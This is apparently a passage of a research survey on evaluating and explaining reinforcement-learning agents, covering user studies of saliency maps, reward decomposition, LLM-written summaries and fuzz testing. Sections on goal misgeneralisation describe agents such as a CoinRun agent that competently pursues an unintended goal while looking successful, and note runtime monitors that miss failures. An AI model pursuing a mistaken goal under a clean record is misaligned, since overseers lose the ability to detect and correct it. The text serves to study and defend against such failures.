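Results are better for robots that learned by imitating people. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) predicted failures on five tasks from the entropy of the robot's planned actions and the novelty of what it saw. High entropy and high novelty roughly correspond to low Confidence and low Familiarity. Their score averaged the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, so guessing would score 0.5. Entropy alone scored 0.74, novelty alone scored 0.67, and an alarm that required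 both scored 0.78.

The combined alarm caught about nine in ten failures, but it also went off in about a third of successful runs. Novelty alone produces false alarms because a robot can often cope with a situation it hasn't seen before. Römer and colleagues chose some settings based on how well they worked on these same tasks, so these figures may somewhat overstate the alarm's accuracy.

More training can make an agent's confidence a worse guide to whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied agents built on a language model. He measured how often a step from a successful run got a higher confidence score than a step from a failed one, where 50% is chance. With low entropy in the model's choice of words as the confidence score, the figure after training was 40% on a text adventure and 43% on a shopping task. Training had made the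 model more certain of its words overall, and most of all on steps that led to failure.

Hathidara had trained the same agents to state their chance of success, scoring each statement against the result. These stated chances reached 72% and 85%. Timing accounted for part of that, because a predictor given only the step number and output length reached 86% and 80%. Any test of the IxDRL scores would need the same check, since Value tends to rise as an agent approaches its goal. Comparing successful and failed traces at the same step would remove that effect.

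Training a monitor on known failures has limits too. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor learned from a robot's attempts at a task with cups. It detected all six attempts that failed at the second cup but missed all four that failed at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

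## Which explanations help people when their understanding is tested?

Researchers rarely test explanations of reinforcement-learning agents on people. Towers and colleagues point out that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study. Some studies only ask participants how helpful an explanation seemed. More informative studies set a task with a right answer, such as picking the better of two agents or working out what an agent is trying to achieve.

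### Adding saliency maps to clips

A video clip shows what an agent does but not which parts of the screen affected its choice. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight those parts. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand an agent better when its clips include the maps.

The maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's Q-value for the chosen action and works backwards through the layers, dividing that value among the units that contributed to it. If a Q-value of 10 came from two units, one might get a share of 7 and the other 3, and each share is then divided among the units in the layer before. By the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to 10. Pixels with larger shares look brighter on the map.

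The study used three Pacman agents. One had trained on the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of each agent, and two saw five clips picked at random. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps over the video. The researchers made ten sets of random clips so that one unusually good or bad selection wouldn't decide the result.

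Participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf.

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better at selecting the important objects. Among those without maps, they were also better at choosing the stronger agent. Huber and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups with maps and those without, though there were hints that maps helped. People who had both HIGHLIGHTS clips and maps tended to write the best descriptions, and people with random clips tended to choose the stronger agent more often if they also had maps.

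Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. One wondered whether it was better for an AI to look around the whole board or to focus on a small area. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps are hard to follow in a moving video and harder to interpret when they explain a game-playing agent. A map that highlights the dog in a photo labeled "dog" needs no further interpretation, but a viewer who sees a ghost highlighted still has to work out whether the agent plans to avoid it, chase it or ignore it. Even with photos, people who saw maps in two earlier studies predicted the program's answer correctly only about 60% of the time.

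People who saw the maps were more likely to write that the agent relied on Pacman's own position, so the maps may have taught them something that clips alone didn't. But two of the researchers who trained the agents wrote the answer key, so a high score shows agreement with their view of the agents. It doesn't show whether the network relied on the highlighted objects.

### Changing the game to test a map

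Experts can misread saliency maps too. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment. Some would be almost impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

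Many programs make a map by blurring or covering a small part of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changes. The game could often never produce the altered screen, so the network's response to it may not reflect how it handles real screens. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead, for example by moving an object, and let the game draw the new screen. They could then check whether the map and the agent's behaviour changed as an explanation predicted.

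In Breakout, good players often knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The map for one agent highlighted the area around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, which should have moved the highlight along with the tunnel. Instead, the highlight faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so the agent's network was responding at least partly to the location rather than to the tunnel itself.

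In Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Researchers tried fixing the score, resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers and making it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance suffered to varying degrees, mostly because it died earlier, but the maps hardly changed. They correctly showed that the network responded to the score, but they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so nobody could have used them to predict how changing the score would affect its play.

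The researchers found little support for another apparent pattern in the Amidar maps, stronger highlighting of enemies close to the player. In 1,000 frames of play, the maps highlighted one of the five enemies significantly more when it was closer and another significantly less. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, distance had almost no effect on the highlighting.

These experiments covered two games and one type of agent, so they don't show that every saliency map is misleading. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to come up with testable ideas about an agent. Someone who can only look at the map can't test those ideas.

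### Splitting the expected reward by source

*Reward decomposition* divides the total reward an agent expects into parts, one for each source. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried it in place of saliency maps. Their agents learned a separate Q-value for every source of reward and chose actions by the total:

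Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a) over all sources c

Suppose a driving agent earns rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-hand lane. In one situation, its Q-values might be:

| Action | From changing lanes | From speeding up | From the right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Speed up | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 |

The agent moves right because it expects 3 more points from changing lanes and only 2 fewer from speed. The right-hand lane contributes the most to both totals, but it doesn't affect the choice because its contribution is the same either way. A viewer who saw only the values for moving right would probably think the right-hand lane was the reason.

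The agent has to learn the separate Q-values during training, so this method isn't purely post-hoc and can't be used on an agent that has learned only total Q-values. Its advantage is that it shows the values the agent uses to choose its actions.

Septon and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 127 people judging four driving agents and 159 judging three Pacman agents. Participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Half of the groups watched these moments as clips, and the other half saw still images with bar charts of the separate Q-values. For each pair of reward sources, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference. Someone guessing would get about a third of the answers right.

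In both studies, people who saw the bar charts gave significantly more correct answers. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than random clips for Pacman but not for driving. Once people had the bar charts, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

Results may have depended on how close an agent's preferences were. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pacman agent valued eating blue ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills. This table gives the share of people who identified the correct preference.

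| What people saw | Driving agent | Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bar charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bar charts | 55% | 31% |

Septon and colleagues take these figures as a sign that combining the two methods can help. For the driving agent, people shown the combination did much better than guessing. For the Pacman agent, however, no group did better than guessing, and adding bar charts to the HIGHLIGHTS moments made almost no difference.

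The task also favoured the bar charts. The researchers used each Pacman agent's Q-values as well as its actions to decide what it preferred, so the charts showed part of the evidence used to set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the question. The format could have helped too, since people can study a still image for longer than a moment in a video. In the Pacman study, the charts covered only the action the agent chose, so viewers could make the mistake in the example above.

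Even so, the question is useful because knowing the reward scheme isn't enough to answer it. Ordinary pills were worth less than anything else Pacman could eat, but the maze contains so many of them that the agent trained on the unweighted rewards pursued them above all. An earlier study that Huber and colleagues describe also found a significant benefit from reward decomposition, but only weak evidence of a benefit from saliency maps.

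### Summaries written by a language model

Clips and charts leave viewers to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour. A language model can instead write a description of it from the agent's recorded episodes. Admoni and colleagues call their version of this method SySLLM. It works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 50 episodes.
2. A program with fixed rules puts every observation and action into words, such as "turn left", and records them with the reward earned so far.
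3. A language model receives this text, a description of the task and instructions for writing the summary. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.
4. The model writes ten summaries. The program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the average. It keeps the summary that is fifth closest to this average, as a compromise between general statements and specific details.

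The language model has no access to the agent's network or Q-values. It can describe what the agent did, but any reason it gives is a guess based on behaviour that a person could also watch. The summary also depends on the program in step 2, because anything the program leaves out can't appear in the summary unless the language model makes it up.

To check the model's summaries for errors, the researchers asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. Three students judged two of the agents, and the other three judged four more. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students then marked whether they agreed with the model's points that they hadn't made themselves. With the same scoring, 82% of the model's points counted as correct.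 All three students who judged one agent rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented content was minimal, but with a score of 82%, a fair number of statements may still be doubtful. The experts also had less evidence than the model, since two minutes of video may not include something that happened in three episodes out of 50. They could have rejected true statements about rare events or accepted false ones that sounded right. A program could check some of these statements against the records. For example, one summary described an agent that follows the right-hand wall, and the program could count how often it did so.

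For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 192. The three agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see well, one could see only a 3 × 3 area, and one moved at random. Each participant first compared a written summary of one agent with HIGHLIGHTS clips of the same agent. About three-quarters preferred the written summary for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, and it got higher ratings on every question.

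Participants were then given either written summaries or HIGHLIGHTS clips and, for each one, picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly for any of the three agents. The paper's abstract describes the written summaries as matching or surpassing the clips, but only the preference ratings support "surpassing". For the short-sighted agent, people with written summaries were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

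Some participants liked the summaries because they explained why an agent made odd turns. Such explanations also carry a risk, because a fluent reason can seem like inside knowledge. One participant wrote that the text had revealed strategies and "code that the agent is using", although the language model had no access to the code.

People could also match a summary correctly without learning that the short-sighted agent failed in 23% of episodes. The researchers list three main points from this agent's summary: it follows the right-hand wall, it reacts only to nearby objects, and it finds keys and doors efficiently and uses them correctly. Someone could use the first two points to pick the right video and still think the agent nearly always opens the door.

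### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could use an explanation to identify an agent's goal. This is a realistic problem for developers, since an agent that has learned the wrong goal can look competent for a while. They trained a separate Ms. Pacman agent for each of four goals:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and each ghost eaten while blue.
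- **Survive:** half a point for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every step alive, so that the best plan is to die quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and tested four kinds of explanation. The first was a short video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its recorded experience. The second used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third stated the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was a saliency map. Each participant answered four questions with each kind of explanation. For each question, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence.

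The questions used 20 game positions, and each position appeared with explanations from all four agents. Participants therefore could not infer the right answer from the position alone, which makes 25% a fair baseline for guessing. In this table, a confident answer is one that the participant marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
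|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got three or four questions right. People shown the saliency maps did no better than that, and only those shown the videos did much better.

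Accuracy varied widely between goals. With videos, people were right 69.3% of the time about the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts, but only 40.5% of the time about the one that ate dots. For the agent that ate dots, slightly more people chose energy pills and ghosts than dots. A Pacman heading for an energy pill eats the dots on the way, so a five-second video can fit either goal.

The agent that was trying to die matters most for anyone looking for faults. About 45% of the people who watched videos of it recognised its goal. Nearly all the others thought it had a sensible goal, either hunting ghosts and pills or trying to survive.

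Predicted rewards worked better for this agent, with 50.5% correct, because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards. Accuracy for the other three goals was about 30%. Participants probably missed some of the information in the charts. An agent rewarded for surviving earns half a point at every step, so an accurate chart would be nearly flat until the agent predicted it would die, whereas rewards for ghosts come in bursts. To use this difference, participants had to know how each goal was scored and work out how the scores would change over time.

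People shown the description of the next action identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the description helped, because they favored that answer whatever they saw. They chose it 144 times out of 400, and only about a third of those choices were correct. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive than trying to lose. Accuracy on the other three goals was slightly below chance.

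With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think people consistently misread the maps because the network gives weight to different features for a goal than people do. That may be true, but if everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time. The overall accuracy of 22.5% is also close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that it could be chance. The results are better evidence that the maps gave people no information about the goal than that the maps misled them.

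*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced this kind of map, reports that people found it easier to interpret than earlier saliency maps in chess. The results may differ because a map of the pieces behind a chess move only has to help someone understand that move, while a map of one moment in Pacman has to support a conclusion about the whole game.

The comparison between the four methods isn't neutral, because members of the research team developed the two most successful ones. Both are also designed to explain an agent's future behaviour, which suits them to questions about its goal. The study didn't include an ordinary clip of the agent continuing to play from the position in question. If such a clip worked as well as a video of a similar moment, developers with access to the simulator wouldn't need to search the agent's past experience.

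Towers and colleagues list other problems. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and four questions per method gave little data on each person. The survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents also sometimes chose moves that served their goals poorly, which would make the goals harder to recognise. Better instructions might raise the scores, particularly for the charts of predicted rewards, which participants found the hardest to understand.

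### Feeling sure and being right

People's opinions of these explanations were a poor guide to how well they worked. The average ratings for understanding were almost the same for the videos (3.56) and the next action in words (3.50), but accuracy was 53.0% with the videos and 28.7% with the next action. Predicted rewards came second in accuracy but last in every rating. A developer who chose between methods by asking users which they understood best would therefore rank the next action in words, which was nearly useless, above predicted rewards, which were somewhat useful.

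People's confidence helped predict whether their answers were correct only with the videos, where 31% of "unconfident" answers were correct, compared with 56% of "confident" ones and 60% of "very confident" ones. Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also correct, but five answers are too few to mean much. When the explanation gave the next action in words, "very confident" answers were correct only 21% of the time, so people couldn't use their confidence to tell which of their answers were right.

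People who took longer overall were only slightly more accurate. The correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.325, so time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people. Correct answers took longer than incorrect ones for the explanation that gave the next action in words, but not for the other three. Towers and colleagues suggest that people used the extra time to imagine how the action could serve each goal. However, the p-value for that difference was 0.029, and with four such tests there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck.

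The other studies found similar gaps. In Septon and colleagues' Pacman study, the bar charts improved accuracy over HIGHLIGHTS clips, but the three groups that had HIGHLIGHTS, bar charts or both all gave average satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. Admoni and colleagues' participants strongly preferred written summaries, but these didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

Towers and colleagues describe Septon's study as one of several in which people performed poorly despite high confidence. That is fair for the hardest comparisons but leaves out the study's main result, that reward decomposition improved people's answers. Ratings can still be worth collecting, because people may not use an explanation they dislike.

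### A better result with several agents

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) reports much more encouraging results for teams of agents. Each agent has its own policy and sees only what is nearby, so no single record contains the order of all the team's actions.

The summaries reconstruct as much of the order of tasks as possible. Suppose robot 1 does task A and then task C, while robot 2 does task B and then helps with task C. The program draws an arrow from A to C and another from B to C. It draws no arrow between A and B because neither robot's record shows which came first. The resulting chart of which tasks must come before others is called a Hasse diagram.

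The researchers tested the summaries on 20 people recruited through university mailing lists. The summaries contained a table of which robots did which tasks, a list of rules about task order, and the three most common plans with their probabilities. Participants also used a comparison version with a separate flowchart for each robot. They answered questions such as whether a robot could complete a task or whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a statistically significant difference.

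Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, even though Boggess and colleagues had first told them how many questions they had got right. The researchers suggest this was because people were used to flowcharts.

The second study tested answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. To answer a "when" question, a program compares points in recorded episodes where the agents completed the task with points where they didn't, then finds the shortest set of conditions that separates the two. If the order of two tasks is unknown, the answer uses "may". For example, the answer could be that robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only if task A is complete, and that task B may also need to be complete.

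This time, 21 people used the explanations to predict what robots would do in a simulated search and rescue mission. The researchers again compared the new method with one they had adapted from work on single agents. Participants' predictions were significantly more accurate with the new explanations for all three types of question, and the average improvement was more than twice the standard deviation. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

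Improvements this large are unusual in user studies, and the choice of comparison method probably explains much of them. The older method treated each robot separately and left out anything uncertain. It could omit a condition that depended on another robot, or include several irrelevant ones. People who relied on it may have lacked information they needed to answer correctly. The new explanations beat a method that wasn't designed for teams, but neither study had a group without any explanation, so the studies didn't measure how much the new explanations help overall.

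### Question, task or method?

These results may differ because of what the studies asked, rather than because one used teams of robots and the other used Pacman. Boggess and colleagues asked about the conditions and order of tasks, which their explanations stated. Towers and colleagues asked about the agent's goals, which none of their explanations stated, so participants had to infer them from a few seconds of behaviour or a single action.

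In most of the other results too, an explanation seems to help most when people can read the answer directly from it, and much less when they need to make a further inference. Reward decomposition helped people judge which rewards an agent prioritised, because the charts show how much the agent expects from each. Predicted rewards helped people identify the one agent with negative rewards, because they could see the minus sign. According to Huber and colleagues, saliency maps were more useful for identifying what an agent pays attention to, and clips for identifying its goals.

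Other differences between the studies could also have contributed. Boggess and colleagues recruited young adults from university mailing lists, who learned two methods with a tutorial or demonstration and earned bonuses for correct answers. Towers and colleagues paid participants a flat £5 to learn four methods in about 14 minutes. The robots completed a few named tasks, while Pacman can move at every step for reasons that have no name. One study compared a new method with an older one, while the other compared each method with guessing.

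An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same agents and varying only the question. For the Ms. Pacman agents, researchers could ask one group for the agent's goal, another for its next move and a third for the situations in which it is likely to die. The statement of the next action was nearly useless for the first question but would be almost perfect for the second. The third question matters most before someone puts an agent to use, but of these studies, only the Frogger study included a similar question, about where agents needed more practice.

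## Can a record of past behaviour reveal failures that have not yet happened?

Success counts, policy summaries and interestingness scores all come from episodes the agent has already played, so they can show only what happened in the settings where someone ran it. A failure may be missing from those episodes because it is rare, or because nobody has put the agent in the situation that causes it. Recording more episodes in the same settings can help reveal rare failures, but not those that occur only in situations nobody has tried.

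### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes on average and a researcher records 200. The chance that all 200 succeed is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The researcher would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of recording at least one failure, and a five-clip summary could still leave it out. A delivery robot that had this failure rate and made 500 trips a day would fail about once every two days.

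The same calculation gives a limit on the failure rate when the record is clean. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 200 clean episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. After 2,000, it could be 0.15%.

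Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. A log that records only whether a robot arrived, for example, can't show that it scraped the walls on the way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If 40 of the 200 clean episodes involved a closed door, the limit for closed doors is 3/40, or 7.5%. If none did, the record sets no limit for closed doors.

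Fear-water, the Frogger agent that never jumps, didn't drown once in 2,000 test games, which puts its chance of drowning below 0.15% per game. That limit holds only if the agent faces the same mix of situations in use as it did in the test. It would not apply if a new version of the game started the frog on a log.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent in a new setting still acts capably but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their CoinRun agent was rewarded correctly, with 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. But in the training levels, running to the end earned the same reward as fetching the coin, so training did not favour fetching the coin. When the researchers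 moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it.

The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles in the changed levels, so it hadn't lost its skills. The researchers also tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so it wasn't aiming for the wall either.

An imperfect substitute for the intended goal can have the same effect. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before opening the last chest.

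A success count can make such an agent look half-competent. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often on its way to the end. The standard agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

More varied training helps, but how much is needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear over quite a large area during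 training.

### What a summary of CoinRun would show

Langosco and colleagues didn't test policy summaries, so what follows is an inference from how the methods work. Clips from the training levels would show the agent leaping over enemies and finishing at the coin. Its estimated chance of success would be high. The check for contradictory goals, which exposed Fear-water, would probably find nothing, because the moments the agent valued most would be next to the coin. A list of infrequent situations couldn't include a coin in the middle of a level, because the agent had never seen one. A moved coin might change a familiarity score, but only once the agent encountered it.

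A viewer could spot the problem in seconds from clips of levels with moved coins, provided the clips showed the agent passing the coin. Clips chosen by the agent's own estimates might miss that moment, because the researchers compared the value network's output for 950 images and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference. Clips centred on the coin would be safer, but someone would first have to suspect that the coin mattered.

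A readable policy may reveal the mistake without testing the agent on new levels. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy for a small grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that particular grid, not the general task. Reading a tree is much harder when the agent works from thousands of pixels, which is why most methods in this field examine behaviour instead.

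### Generating situations the agent has not met

One alternative is to create new situations and see how the agent responds. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with a generator, a neural network that learns to draw screens from the agent's environment:

1. The trained agent plays, with one move in ten at random, and the program records 10,000 screens.
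2. The generator learns to compress each screen into 100 numbers and redraw it from them. Training penalises errors most in the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice, and also penalises redrawn screens that change the agent's output.
3. The user chooses a target, such as a screen on which even the best action has a low Q-value.
4. The program adjusts the 100 numbers step by step until the generator draws a screen that meets the target, while keeping the numbers within the range it learned from.

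One target is a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same measure of importance, but here the program is not limited to recorded screens.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers generated screens on which the agent gave a high value to each action in turn. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, when the only sensible action is to go up. Because these screens appeared for every action, the researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface. They ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. This failure was already in the record, as they acknowledge, so the generated screens only made it quicker to find.

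The driving experiment is a better test. The agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. The researchers then generated 16 screens for which it predicted a low reward. These showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but no imminent collision with a person. When the researchers tested the agent among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

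The missing pedestrians were a useful clue but not proof. The generator had presumably learned from the same careful pedestrians, so it may have been bad at drawing a person in front of the car. The researchers needed the second simulator to be sure, and they had to think of building it. A generator trained on ordinary CoinRun levels might likewise never draw a coin away from the wall.

Generated screens can also be wrong. Rupprecht and colleagues tested their generators by having agents play from redrawn screens instead of the real ones. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert, so the Q*bert generator lost or distorted details the agent needed. The method also does not check whether the game could produce a given screen, and an agent's bad choice on an impossible screen may not matter in practice.

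The evidence that the screens are new is also limited. In 73% of samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from those in the closest training screen, but blurry drawing or a shifted background could produce such differences without creating a new kind of situation.

### Searching for failures

Generating starting conditions instead of screens avoids some of these problems, because the simulator then computes what happens next. This is the idea behind *fuzz testing*, a software engineering technique in which one program feeds another large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues for deliberately searching for failures, because ordinary evaluation is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

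*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing. The agents controlled the mountain car, a two-legged robot on rough ground and a car in the driving simulator CARLA. In 1,000 random tests, they failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively. Each method then had 12 hours to find failures. The researchers call every failure a crash, even when the agent only runs out of time.

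The table gives averages over five runs. The last column shows how many groups a clustering program found when it sorted the driving crashes by behaviour.

| Method | How it looks for crashes | Mountain car | Two-legged robot | Driving | Groups of driving crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Picks starting conditions at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Favours starts where small changes affect the reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
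| CureFuzz | Favours novel situations | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual starts with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops tests that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | Searches for crashes that differ from each other | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time selecting tests. Guidance was more useful for driving, where a method could run only about 2,000 tests in 12 hours. But the driving results varied so much between runs that five runs are too few for a reliable ranking. MDPFuzz's average of 291, for example, had a standard deviation of about 160.

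The large totals overstate how many different weaknesses the methods found, because two crashes counted as distinct if they had different starting conditions or followed different paths. The two-legged robot's 11,945 crashes fell into only about 13 groups. MDPFuzz's driving crashes fell into 2.0 groups, which may be the lowest possible figure, since the usual way of choosing the number of groups needs at least two. G-Model, the only method in the comparison with a learned generator, found fewer driving crashes than MDPFuzz but the widest variety.

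The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting conditions. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method misses many crashes, and they recommend combining them. Still, different starting conditions can expose the same weakness. When the researchers trained a program to recognise the two-legged robot's crashes using those found by one method, it recognised those found by other methods with at least 93% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because the program saw the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been toppling.

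MDPFuzz searches for difficult starting conditions, so about 15% of its driving tests ended in a crash, compared with under 7% of random tests. A crash rate from such a search doesn't estimate how often the agent will fail in use. The rule of three also doesn't apply when a search finds no crashes, because it requires random tests drawn from the expected conditions.

Fixing the crashes that a search finds doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. Kang and colleagues retrained the two-legged robot's agent on crashes from QDFuzz. QDFuzz then found 1,414 crashes, down from 2,418, but MDPFuzz found 11,702, up from 8,952. When they retrained the agent on crashes from SeqDivFuzz instead, which had found only 85, every method found between 2% and 80% fewer crashes. Anyone who retrains an agent this way should therefore test it with a different search from the one that supplied the crashes.

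### Impossible tests and missing variations

A search can also create a task that no agent could complete. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start, which excludes impossible tasks but also excludes real weaknesses that the two policies share. If the second CoinRun policy had also trained with every coin at the end of the level, both would miss a moved coin, and the check would exclude that failure.

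Researchers face a similar problem when they choose difficult levels for training. If they pick levels only by low score, they may choose ones where nobody could score much. *Regret* corrects for this by measuring the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. If the best possible score is 10 and the agent gets 2, the regret is 8, while a level where nobody can score has a regret of 0. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training to keep worst-case regret low helps prevent goal misgeneralisation. Training to improve the worst-case score can still produce goal misgeneralisation when some situations offer little reward to anyone.

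A search also covers only what its designer allows it to change. The search could alter 15 numbers for the two-legged robot, including details of the terrain, and 63 for the driving agent, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. A CoinRun search that changed the enemies and platforms but kept the coin at the end might never find the problem. The designer also has to define failure correctly. If the search counted reaching the end of the level as success, it would record a run as successful even when the agent missed the coin.

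### Mapping capabilities with queries

Searches produce a list of failures, but a user may want to know the conditions under which the agent can do something. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, combined recorded behaviour with experiments designed to find those conditions:

1. The program gives the agent random tasks in a simulator and records the states it passes through.
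2. It translates each state into terms that the user has supplied, such as "the monster is alive" or "the player has the key". Each change in these terms becomes a candidate capability.
3. For every candidate and every term, it considers whether the term must be true beforehand, must be false or makes no difference.
4. It designs a test whose result would differ between two of these possibilities, puts the agent in the starting state and checks whether it can reach the next one. It then rules out any possibility that doesn't fit the result.

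In one of the four test games, a hero must defeat a monster, collect a key and leave through a door. To find out whether the hero needs the key to defeat the monster, the program can start the hero beside the monster without the key. If the hero still wins, the key isn't a condition for defeating the monster. The program works out the effects of each capability in the same way.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave 43 of them descriptions of six capabilities in this game and 41 of them descriptions of the keystrokes. Both groups had to work out how the agent could get from one picture of the game to another. People with the capability descriptions were faster on all five questions and got more answers right. The comparison is weak because planning a route key by key is laborious however well someone understands the agent. The agents also followed hand-written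 policies or standard search algorithms, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on policies learned by trial and error.

In principle, queries could reveal the CoinRun agent's failure. If the user's terms included "the coin is beside the end wall", the program would have to test whether this was a condition for getting the coin. It would start the agent in a level where the coin was elsewhere, and the agent would run past it. The program would then output a description in which the agent can get the coin only when it is beside the wall. This would be a good warning, though it would describe a mistaken goal as a lack of ability.

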